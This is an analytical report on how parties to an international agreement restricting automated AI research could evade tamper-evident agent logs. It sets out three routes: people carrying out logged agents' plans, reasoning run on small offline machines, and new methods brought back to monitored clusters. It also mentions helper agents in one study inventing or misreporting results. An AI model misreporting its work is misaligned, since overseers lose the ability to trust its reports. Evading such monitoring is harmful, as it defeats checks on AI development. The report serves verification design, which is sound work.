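# Moving automated AI research steps to unlogged people and small offline machines

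## What would an attested log of AI research record, and what would it miss?

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. They propose changes to how models learn, write the code to try those changes, run the trials and interpret the results. These systems are agents, AI models that act over many steps (editing files, starting programs) with little human direction. Several leading developers explicitly aim to fully automate their own research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to reach this goal by 2028, according to an August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy think tank.

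Some researchers fear that such a process would advance faster than anyone could oversee it, and they have proposed international agreements to restrict it. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025). It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Rivals who sign such an agreement will want to check on one another, and one way is to keep a tamper-evident log of what agents do in data centers.

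A log covers only the machines that keep it. A party that wanted to continue forbidden research could have logged agents write plans and then have people carry them out by hand. It could also run the AI's reasoning on unlogged laptops. Both moves would slow the research, and if the slowdown were large enough, few parties would bother. Nobody appears to have measured the slowdown directly, so any estimate has to combine evidence about its parts.

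### One turn of the research cycle

A language model consists of billions of numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. A program shows the model some text, measures how badly the model predicted it, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. The optimizer is the rule for making these adjustments. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce an output from a prompt, and the parameters stay fixed during it.

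Suppose a team wants a better optimizer. The work involves six research steps. First, someone chooses an idea, such as making smaller updates to certain kinds of parameter. Second, someone plans the test, including which small model to train, on what data, how many times, and what result would count as success. Third, someone writes the code. Fourth, the team trains the small model with the old optimizer and again with the new one, using the same data and the same amount of computation. Fifth, someone checks whether the difference between the two runs is real or comes from chance or a bug. Sixth, the team decides what to do next, such as dropping the idea, adjusting it, or trying it on a model ten times larger.

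Agents already do a good deal of this. IFP divides the skills involved into software engineering, which covers the code for experiments and training runs, and research taste, which is the judgment about what to try. Researchers at Anthropic found that, under a fixed time budget, the company's models significantly outperform humans at speeding up model training, a task very like the example above. On taste, IFP cites an open-ended project on an AI safety problem in which Anthropic's models reached a 97% improvement, against 23% for two human researchers given a similar five to seven days. That is one project and two people, and IFP calls the evidence on taste less clear than the evidence on engineering. Scher (2026), the lead author of the draft agreement, writes in a follow-up, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, that humans "remain important in the process" at the frontier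 companies. How much all this speeds up research is contested.

When an agent does the research, five of the six steps are inference and only the experiment is training. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 algorithms, training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, and Scher adds that inference needs relatively few chips. An inspector who watches for large training runs can therefore miss all five inference steps, which a log of agents is meant to record.

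### How the log works

The log rests on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard function computes from a piece of data, and changing a single character of the data yields a completely different fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, uses a typical construction. Each entry carries a running number, the fingerprint of the entry before it, and a fingerprint of its own, which the system computes from the other two and the entry's content:

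h(n) = H( h(n−1), n, m(n) )

Here m(n) is the content of entry n and H is the hash function. If an operator later edits entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 41, and anyone who recomputes the chain from the beginning will find the mismatch. Deleting an entry leaves a gap in the numbering.

An operator who controls the whole database could also rewrite everything from entry 40 onwards and recompute all the later fingerprints. The new chain would be internally consistent, so only an outsider who had saved the latest fingerprint before the rewrite could detect the change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that an append-only log inside the operator's own domain may give evidence of tampering, but everyone else still has to trust the operator. The operator of a treaty log would therefore need to deposit its fingerprints with another party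 at short intervals.

Even then, the chain protects only what the software wrote and doesn't show which software wrote it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) points out that an operator could swap in a different model, or switch off a filter, and still produce a well-formed, correctly signed log. Attestation addresses this with cryptographic proof from the hardware of what it is running. One common version uses a small security chip called the Trusted Platform Module. As the computer starts, the chip combines fingerprints of each component that loads into a single value that depends on their exact sequence. It signs this value with a key that it holds, and an independent verifier compares the value with the one that the approved configuration should give. The verifier also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in its signature, which stops an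 operator from replaying an old answer from when the machine ran the approved configuration. To tie the log to the machine, the chip signs the log entry's fingerprint in the same statement.

Sokolov tested this in a small experiment. The check passed when everything was in order. When he substituted a different fingerprint for the model, the signature was still valid but the values no longer matched the reference. A replayed statement failed the freshness check, and a forged log entry also failed. But he ran these tests on a software imitation of the security chip, with an invented log and a stand-in for the model's fingerprint. The results show that the protocol is coherent, which is all Sokolov claims.

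Most of the components of an attested log are in use somewhere. Hash chains and signatures are routine. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the trusted execution environments, sealed-off areas of a processor, that Intel and ARM build into their chips. Nvidia already ships a version called Confidential Computing for its AI chips. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists several young projects that make tamper-evident logs for agents, along with a draft format for agent audit records at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. Older attestation frameworks from software supply chains assume a fixed sequence of build steps, which, according to *NovaFabric* (2026), fits poorly with an agent's branching, partly random work.

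Nobody can yet count on the assembled system to work across a data center whose owner is trying to defeat it. One obstacle, according to Scher, is that the hardware and software of current AI chips are proprietary, which makes it hard to have a chip attest to the identity of the model it runs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) surveyed verification through the security features of AI chips and through devices attached to them, and concluded that states could probably get around both until research makes substantial progress. IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification.

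### Intact is different from complete

A log can omit events even if every entry in it is genuine. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes integrity, which means that nobody has altered the recorded events, from completeness, which means that every event was recorded. Signatures and hash chains provide integrity, but they cannot provide completeness because no field in a log reveals an event that nobody recorded.

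Zhao tests a log for completeness against a second record, which someone else keeps at a point that every relevant action must pass through. In his worked example, an office agent sends email. The agent's own log may omit a message, but every outgoing message goes through the firm's mail gateway, which keeps its own list. An auditor who compares the two records may find a claim such as "every email had approval" supported, contradicted or undecidable. Without the second record, the auditor can still find the claim contradicted, since one unapproved email is enough, but can never find it supported. Zhao proves this under an explicit model.

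This limitation is serious for AI research. Inside a monitored data center, power meters and network taps might serve as the gateway. They can indicate how much computation took place, and inspectors can check whether the logged activity accounts for it. There is no gateway for a person working with a notebook or an offline laptop. A perfect attested log could therefore contradict the claim that a country does no restricted research (whatever research an agreement prohibits), but it could not support that claim.

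Two smaller requirements are that the log records the content of each event as well as the event itself, and that it keeps this content. Zhao observes that one current standards draft requires a log to record which action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. The research equivalent would be an entry showing that an agent started a program but not which program. In the *aiAuthZ* design, the operator can erase old content for privacy while the chain of fingerprints still verifies. That is sensible for customer data, but an agreement that relied on going back to old plans would have to forbid such erasure for a long time.

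### The proposals

No agreement of this kind is in force as of October 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not exist, and in August 2026 IFP recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The closest existing law is Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events. Those duties start to apply in December 2027, and they do not restrict research or require cryptographic tamper-evidence.

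The draft by Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits both the scale of training and research into better algorithms. It measures training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, and those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Its possible checks on chips in declared facilities include inspectors, cameras, power measurements, on-chip mechanisms, and rerunning declared workloads to see whether they match. They do not include agent logs, because the drafters concentrated on training. As of August 2025, they did not think existing AI systems were capable enough for their inference to advance superintelligence much, a judgment that has quickly become outdated. They warned that controls on inference would be more invasive, and would become necessary once AI could substantially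 automate AI development.

Scher takes up that problem in June 2026. The mechanisms he catalogs include automatic screening of everything that passes through a model on monitored chips (prompts, outputs and tool use) and a cryptographically signed ledger of an organization's code. Together these two come close to an attested log of research. He thinks companies could easily add AI research to the uses they already screen for, but that proving to outside inspectors that the screening is comprehensive would be very hard. Attestation is meant to provide that proof.

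Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an essay in the magazine AI Frontiers, think verification can begin without the cryptography. Under their "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would sit inside each other's AI companies with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. They argue that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of every experiment. Inspectors could then enforce fairly detailed rules, such as a limit on how long agents may work on their own. The proposal relies on human inspectors instead of hardware proof, and it would probably expose more of a company's affairs than any log of agents, since it covers staff too. Outside the inspected companies, the essay relies on chip sales records, satellite images and electricity use, which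 would rule out large hidden projects but miss small ones.

The IFP report, the most cautious of the four, recommends preparing for a slowdown but not starting one now. The preparation includes setting thresholds at which companies would shift resources away from the riskiest automated research. So that countries could check whether others had made this shift, the report also recommends that government and industry build a pilot data center with verification throughout.

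### Where monitoring stops

Every scheme that monitors hardware must set a minimum amount to monitor. Article V of the Scher et al. draft requires governments to place any set of AI chips with a capacity "greater than 16 H100-equivalents" in declared, monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip that performs about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. This hardware threshold is separate from what the draft calls the "Monitored Threshold", which is 10^22 FLOP and applies to training runs.

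The drafters chose the two numbers to fit together. Sixteen H100s using faster 8-bit arithmetic, at half their peak rate, perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Someone below the hardware threshold could thus do a modest training run unobserved, but a prohibited one would take years.

One reason not to set the line below 16 chips is that small sites are hard to detect. Scher and colleagues judge that finding sites with 100,000 chips is easy and that 10,000 is probably still easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100, so a line at 16 is already ambitious, though they contemplate 8. A lower line would also start to cover ordinary people's computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines and say it would be morally undesirable to try. Little of the technical literature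 covers computing at this small a scale. Baker and colleagues, for example, consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months.

If research continued, a fixed threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would also allow increasingly capable models to be trained below it. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the threshold would have to drop to fewer than 2 H100-equivalents after two years to keep pace. This decline is the drafters' main reason for restricting research, and it means that successful evasion of the restrictions would also make the remaining monitoring less effective.

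Article VIII of the draft sets no minimum quantity of hardware for banned research, so the optimizer experiment run on a single workstation would be unobserved but just as illegal as one run in a data center. Thresholds in chips or FLOP also do not apply to what a person thinks, writes down or types.

### Three routes around the log

The possibilities reduce to three cases, which the optimizer example can illustrate.

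In case A, people carry out plans made by logged agents. For example, someone asks a logged agent how to improve the optimizer, and the agent proposes a change and a test. A person then writes the code on an unlogged computer, runs the small experiment and reads the result. The log contains the request, the plan and any follow-up questions, because everything that enters or leaves a logged agent is recorded, but it doesn't contain the work the person did in between. Detection still depends on someone recognizing that the plan is for forbidden work, and Scher warns that users or models may disguise such work as permitted.

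Case B moves the reasoning to a small offline system (a laptop, workstation or handful of chips) that runs an AI model without attestation or logging. The model would typically be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models already released in this way. The log contains no record of this reasoning, and its numbering shows no gap because no entry was ever due.

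In case C, which follows A or B, the new optimizer works on a small model and its owners want to use it to train a large one. Scher describes violators who do restricted research on small secret clusters and then turn to the big monitored ones, because those have most of the computing power. The new method then has to appear in the training code. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would have to approve the code for any run above 10^22 FLOP and check it against a list of permitted techniques. A novel optimizer would stand out even if nobody knew where it came from. This check would not catch a party that also does its large-scale training in secret.

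| Case | Who plans | Who carries out the plan | What reaches a log or inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Logged agent | People, outside the log | The request and the plan |
| B | Small offline system, perhaps with people | People or the offline system | Nothing |
| C | As in A or B | As in A or B, then a monitored cluster | The new method in the training code, and the plan if the work began as A |

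### Who might take them

Scher considers three kinds of violator. The first is a covert state project with very good security and perhaps secret data centers. Inspectors may not even suspect it exists. The second is established developers such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which inspectors know about, and which are very good at AI and generally obey the law. The third is rogue academics and other poorly funded researchers, who may act from ideology. Scher expects them to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a wholly new approach.

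The cases do not suit all of these actors equally. An established developer has logged agents, skilled staff to carry out their plans and a monitored cluster to return to, so A and C are its natural routes. It also has the most to lose if someone reads the log. A rogue researcher may have little besides a workstation, which leaves B. A state project with a secret data center can run capable agents there at full speed and does not need to substitute people or laptops, which is why Scher ranks hidden data centers as the most difficult challenge. Small machines and human labor matter to a state only to the extent that the rest of the agreement works and chip tracking has kept it from hiding anything larger.

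## How much slower is research when people carry out the agents' plans?

Research is slower in Case A, or human execution, than in a laboratory where agents do everything, for four reasons. A model reads and writes much faster than a person. It can respond as soon as a run ends, while a person may be away. A company can run thousands of copies of it at once. And people will sometimes make mistakes when they carry out a plan they didn't write.

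The speed that an evader would give up is uncertain, and much less well known than the speed at which people work. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND Corporation paper, that it is unclear how much AI is accelerating this research, partly because AI companies do not systematically report how much of it they have automated.

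### Reading and typing

An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, according to Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, who reviewed measurements from the better part of a century. Guidelines for spoken presentations in English recommend 160. To compare these with other activities, Zheng and Meister convert them all into bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The typist's rate is therefore

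2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

The same calculation gives 13 bits a second for the spoken presentation. Rates for other activities are similar, at about 7 for expert Tetris play and about 18 for a record holder memorizing a deck of cards. Zheng and Meister conclude that human behavior in general runs at about 10 bits a second. This rate counts only choices that affect the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that striking a key harder or blinking between keystrokes adds nothing because the text stays the same.

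Not everyone accepts 10 bits a second as a general limit. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but he thought that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. That objection matters little here, because writing code doesn't depend on processes like walking. Zheng and Meister's own table is harder to reconcile with the limit, since it lists speech at 39 bits a second and reading at 28 to 45. By the conversion they use for typing, that reading rate is roughly 340 to 540 words a minute. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimated only 3 to 4 bits a second for the mental work of selecting and prioritizing information. Ten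 is best read as an order of magnitude, and a particular task may run several times faster or slower.

Suppose, for illustration, that an experiment needs a program of 2,000 lines with 40 characters each, or 80,000 characters. Language models read and write in tokens, chunks of text that average about four characters, so the program is about 20,000 tokens. At 80 tokens a second, a model writes it in about four minutes. A person who copies it from a screen at 40 words (200 characters) a minute needs 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours. The advanced typist would still need more than two hours, and probably longer in practice, because expert typists rely on the predictability of ordinary prose, and code is full of brackets and invented names. Zheng and Meister note that expert typists slow down steeply on random characters, though code is not random.

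So the person takes almost 100 times as long as the model. Copying the file takes seconds, so hardly anyone would retype a program except to keep the transfer out of the log, which can record the export of a file from a logged system to an outside machine. Retyping avoids only that record, because the log already contains the agent's output, including the whole program.

Alternatively, the agent could describe the experiment in a few paragraphs and a programmer could write the 2,000 lines unaided, so that the log holds only the description. This takes longer than typing alone because the programmer also has to work out the code, and how much longer depends on the programmer. Everyone did AI research this way until a few years ago. The factor of 100 applies to producing text, which has never been the main part of research.

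### The wait in every cycle

Once a program is written, a person running an experiment changes a setting or fixes a bug, runs the program, reads the result and decides on the next change, many times over. If an experiment takes 200 of these edit-run-read cycles and each needs ten minutes of human time, the total is 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, a little over four working days. An agent that needed one minute per cycle would take a little over three hours. These numbers are also illustrative.

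How much the difference matters depends on how long the program runs. If one run lasts r minutes, the person's cycle takes r + 10 and the agent's takes r + 1, so that

slow-down = (r + 10) / (r + 1)

| Length of one run | 200 cycles with a person | 200 cycles with an agent | Slow-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 37 hours | 7 hours | 5.5 times |
| 10 minutes | 67 hours | 37 hours | 1.8 times |
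| 1 hour | 233 hours | 203 hours | 1.15 times |
| 10 hours | 2,033 hours | 2,003 hours | 1.01 times |

The delay is severe for debugging, where a program often fails within seconds and most of the time is spent waiting for the person, but it adds very little to a long training run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a project in which an agent's last test ran for nine hours on three data-center chips. Ten minutes of human attention would have added less than 2% to that time.

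The table leaves out one factor that increases the slowdown and another that reduces it. People go home, so a run that ends at seven in the evening may sit until nine the next morning, and for runs of an hour or so this could add more delay than the ten minutes do. But many cycles never needed an agent. A short script can handle a parameter sweep, in which the same program runs at many different settings, and researchers were writing such scripts long before they had agents. Someone who launches fifty runs before leaving the office spends the ten minutes once. This works only where the settings can be fixed in advance, which rules out most debugging.

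One more delay occurs only in case A. When a result is puzzling, the person may want to ask the logged agent about it. To get a useful answer, they have to describe the experiment in detail, and the log records the whole description. An evader therefore has a reason to ask few questions, which makes the project depend more on what its own staff can work out.

### Thousands of agents, a few hundred people

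The loss of parallel work is harder to make up than the loss of typing speed. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays of agent work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure describes how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The Rundown AI adds that it counts how long agents run, regardless of what they produce. Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running concurrently that same month.

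Scher cites estimates of the workforce relevant to frontier AI that range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company. He considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. One company's agents may therefore be about as numerous as all the people in the world with the relevant skills, and the agents can run around the clock. For example, 30,000 agents running without a break would work as many hours in a week as 126,000 people on a 40-hour schedule.

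That comparison overstates the agents' contribution. An hour of an agent's time is worth less than an hour of a good researcher's, and some of those agents are surely waiting for a run to finish or checking one another's work. But the overstatement would have to be enormous for a covert project to be able to close the gap by hiring. An agreement would also shrink the pool of people to hire. Scher informally guesses that criminalizing the research would cut the total effort going into it to 1–10% of its former level, though he calls this speculative. Applied to 30,000 people, that leaves the equivalent of 300 to 3,000, divided among all the violators in the world. Each recruit is also one more person who might reveal the project.

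A better argument on the evader's side is that most of the lost output would have been wasted, because people have limited attention for absorbing what agents produce. The best evidence on this comes from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging.

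The average active developer at the company went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Because the company also had more active developers, total volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of people acting as reviewers grew only 1.5 times. As a result, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. When people did review AI-written changes, those changes took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging than comparable changes did.

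Reverts at the company did not become more common, so code quality did not suddenly collapse. However, He and colleagues warn that their measures would miss slower damage.

The company kept its pace by letting AI check AI's work. That is not possible in case A, because an AI reviewer in a monitored data center is itself a logged agent. People would have to do the checking as well as the writing.

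The preferred estimate from He and colleagues, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is that AI tools multiplied output by about 1.5. The raw figure is about 2.1. Both are far below a factor of 100, even though the company had unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, which He and colleagues regard as close to the best case. If the gain simply reversed when the tools disappeared, developers would lose between a third and a half of their output, a substantial loss but one that a determined project could bear. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI, and it measures the number of changes, not their worth. It also describes people working with AI. A laboratory that had taken people out of most of the cycle would lose far more by putting them back.

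### Errors on the way from plan to result

People who carry out the agents' plans also make mistakes, and some of these set the research back. If the typist in the earlier example leaves one uncorrected mistake in every 1,000 characters, the program contains 80. Most will stop the program from running, so the typist will find them quickly, though fixing them will take some extra cycles. Mistakes that let the program run are more dangerous. For example, a misplaced decimal point in the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the model is, can make a good optimizer look useless. The person then reports to the agent that the idea failed, and the next plan starts from a false result.

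Written plans also leave gaps. "Train with the usual settings" may be clear to whoever wrote the code for the last experiment but ambiguous to everyone else. An agent that both plans and codes an experiment uses the same context for both steps, while people who take over after the planning have to guess what was meant or ask.

Agents make mistakes too. In the projects Kirgis and colleagues studied, helper agents invented or misreported results five times. The main agent, which was instructed to double-check their work, caught all five. People can double-check as well, but that takes time they are already short of.

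*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is a randomized trial and the closest thing to a controlled test of people carrying out AI advice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to attempt a series of tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone had internet access, and half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants had eight weeks and were not taught how to do the work.

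Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence, and chance easily explains the difference. In an after-the-fact analysis of all the tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with no benefit. The effect on partial progress was clearer. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

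In a task directly relevant to case A, which required choosing DNA fragments and reagents, the models often gave wrong answers. Participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to request the right ones because they didn't know enough to notice the models' errors.

The trial's numbers shouldn't be applied directly to AI research. Its participants were novices, mostly undergraduates, whereas an AI developer that wanted to evade an agreement would have experts who can tell a bad plan from a good one. Lab biology also requires steady hands and sterile technique, and a failed culture may set the work back a week, while a failed program usually wastes only minutes and often prints an error message. The models date from mid-2025, which makes them old for this field. The trial also compared people who had AI advice with people who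 had none. The relevant comparison for case A is between people who follow an agent's plan and an agent that carries out the plan itself, which the trial didn't test. The trial does support the modest conclusion that a model's good performance on written tests may not necessarily lead to good results when someone else does the work.

### Which parts of the work fit on a page

The four losses affect some research steps much more than others. Some steps produce a short but very valuable answer, such as which experiment to run next or why a run failed. Picking one experiment out of 1,000 conveys about ten bits, which by Zheng and Meister's estimate is what human behavior conveys in a second. A person can read a page of reasons for the choice in a minute or two. Limits on reading and typing therefore don't hold back this kind of advice.

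Other steps are valuable for the amount of work they involve. A one-paragraph summary of 2,000 lines of working code can't replace the code, a parameter sweep is informative because all the settings were run, and debugging may take dozens of small attempts. When people carry out these steps themselves, they lose most of what an agent offers.

The reason a run failed may fit in one sentence, but an agent may need to read thousands of lines of output to find it, and someone has to give the agent that output.

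When people carry out the agents' plans, the evader keeps the agents' advice but loses their labor. Whether that is worthwhile for the evader depends on how good the advice is. Kirgis and colleagues provide the most direct test so far. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resembles its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, got six days for each question, $3,000 worth of model use, and chips for its experiments. The original authors, who were hard to fool because they had spent months on the same questions, then graded the resulting papers as they would grade a conference submission.

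The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Humans helped only with logistics, such as supplying passwords and fixing a fault in the software that ran the agent. Nine of the team's 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Despite the successful engineering, the authors rated the research poorly, giving one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

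The agents' mistakes are more informative than their scores. Their first ideas were reasonable, and both human authors recognized them as similar to their own first approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches in 14 hours, gave up on all of them with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no solution of that type existed. One author called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults that the human authors did, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

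An evader with a strong team would gain little from this, because the agent's opening plan would be roughly what the team would have thought of anyway. A weaker team might gain more from a page of ideas at the level of an expert's first attempt, but it would also have more trouble carrying them out. The agents' worst failures came later, when they had to decide what to do about disappointing results. In case A, people make those decisions or can overrule the agent's, so a mixed team might well do better than the agents did alone. Kirgis and colleagues did not test mixed teams.

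OpenAI's figures also suggest that agents still depend on people. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it describes as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet The Rundown AI reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene, and OpenAI's success charts leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. An intervention may be brief, though, and a researcher who redirects an agent once in an afternoon still avoids most of the work they would have to do if people carried out the agent's plans. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, likewise finds that AI now helps mainly as an assistant. According to Sarma and colleagues, no disclosed system sets its own research agenda.

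One result seems to suggest the opposite. IFP's main evidence that AI has good research taste was the safety project in which Anthropic's models far outdid two human researchers. Kirgis and colleagues list what appears to be the same experiment among the tasks with an automatic score, in which several agents worked in parallel and could measure how well each attempt had done. If it is the same experiment, much of the achievement may have come from trying many things quickly and keeping what worked. That is a real advantage, but it depends on making many attempts and would be lost if people had to carry them out.

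The evidence against the agents' judgment is very limited, because Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this as a possible bias. A repeat of one project with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all the failures, so they probably weren't caused by one model or its surrounding software. But the team could not test what was then Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research.

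They also do not know how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research. Much of it may consist of improving well-defined scores, as in the optimizer example, where success means a lower error for the same computation. Agents already do very well at that kind of work by running many quick trials. An evader who relied on people to carry out those trials would have to run them at human speed. If progress depends more on rare good ideas, the evader loses less by giving up the agents' labor, but today's agents also have less to contribute.

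This could change quickly. An agent with better judgment than the people it advises could put months of progress into a page that takes two minutes to read. People would read and type no faster than they do now, but those limits would protect an agreement much less. A treaty designer who relied on slow human execution would therefore need to repeat tests like those of Kirgis and colleagues with each new generation of models, and to watch the quality of the agents' plans more closely than their coding speed.

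## How capable are AI systems that run on laptops and other small machines?

Case B avoids most of the delays of having people do the work, because a small offline system still writes the code and reads the results. But the evader has to use a weaker model, since the strongest models are closed and the strongest open-weight ones are too large for most small machines.

### Memory and speed

A model runs at full speed only if its parameters fit in the machine's fast memory. The amount it needs is

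memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes, so a model with 30 billion parameters takes 60 GB. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, cuts this to 15 GB. This rounding, called quantization, reduces quality only slightly, according to CodeSOTA (2026), a website that compares AI hardware.

The text a model is processing also takes up memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token in a cache. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, worked out the total for gaming cards in 2025. It assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter at 4 bits, about 7 GB of cache for a context of 8,000 tokens, and about 2 GB for everything else. Under these assumptions, Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB that cost under $2,500, can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters.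 A context of 20,000 tokens, the length of the example program in the previous section, would need about 16 GB of cache, which lowers the limit to roughly 25 billion parameters. Epoch notes that some techniques shrink the cache.

The same arithmetic gives rough ceilings for other machines. The first row instead gives the size of a model that *ExecuGraph*, a 2026 paper on coding agents, actually ran on a laptop.

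| Machine | Memory | Model size at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with a small graphics chip | 6 GB | 7 billion parameters |
| Gaming card | 32 GB | 40 billion |
| Large desktop workstation | 256 GB | 450 billion |
| Sixteen H100s | 1,280 GB | 2.3 trillion |

Memory also limits speed. To write one token, the machine has to read every parameter it uses, so for a single user

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

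where bandwidth is the amount of data that the memory delivers each second. A laptop with a bandwidth of 400 GB/s and a 15 GB model can write at most 27 tokens a second. At that speed, the 20,000-token program takes about 12 minutes, compared with four minutes at 80 tokens a second.

An agent running on a laptop is still much faster than a person. In the previous section's debugging example, a person needed ten minutes per cycle and an agent needed one. If the agent spends that whole minute writing, the laptop needs three. If each cycle also includes a one-minute run, 200 cycles take 13 hours on the laptop, compared with 7 for the logged agent and 37 for the person. This comparison optimistically assumes that the small model needs no more cycles than the large one.

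Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. The machine still has to hold all the parameters in memory, but it reads fewer of them for each token. A 30-billion-parameter model that uses 3 billion at a time still takes 15 GB, but its maximum speed rises from 27 to about 270 tokens a second. Real speeds are lower. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) gives a range of roughly 30 to 80 tokens a second for consumer chips. *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026) reports results for two such models on one server, with 30 tokens a second from a model with 10 billion active parameters and 17 from one with 32 billion.

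This design suits desktop computers that have plenty of memory but only moderate bandwidth. *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* finds that coding models with 10 to 15 billion active parameters fit on desktops with 128 to 256 GB. Their reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, roughly match those of models that need more than 400 GB. So a small offline system can be considerably more capable than a laptop.

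Nearly all such machines are unable to run the biggest open-weight models. Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). At 4 bits, Kimi K3 takes about 1,400 GB of memory, slightly more than sixteen H100s can hold. The draft's threshold is also 16 H100-equivalents, but this is a coincidence that a treaty designer shouldn't rely on, because the threshold counts computing capacity. Running a model depends mostly on memory, and some chips offer more memory for the same computing capacity.

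A machine can run a model that doesn't fit in its fast memory, but very slowly. The newsletter Understanding AI describes someone who ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with over a trillion parameters, on a personal computer at half a token per second. A 20,000-token program would take 11 hours to write at that speed.

### How far small models trail the frontier

Epoch's 2025 study, *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, is the main evidence on models that fit on one gaming graphics card. Epoch selected the best open-weight models of up to 28 billion parameters in the RTX 4090 period and up to 40 billion in the RTX 5090 period. It fitted a straight line to their scores over time and another to the scores of the best models of any kind. The lag is the average time between the two lines reaching the same score.

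The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broader exam. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which includes both tests, it was 6.3 months. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, it was 12.4 months.

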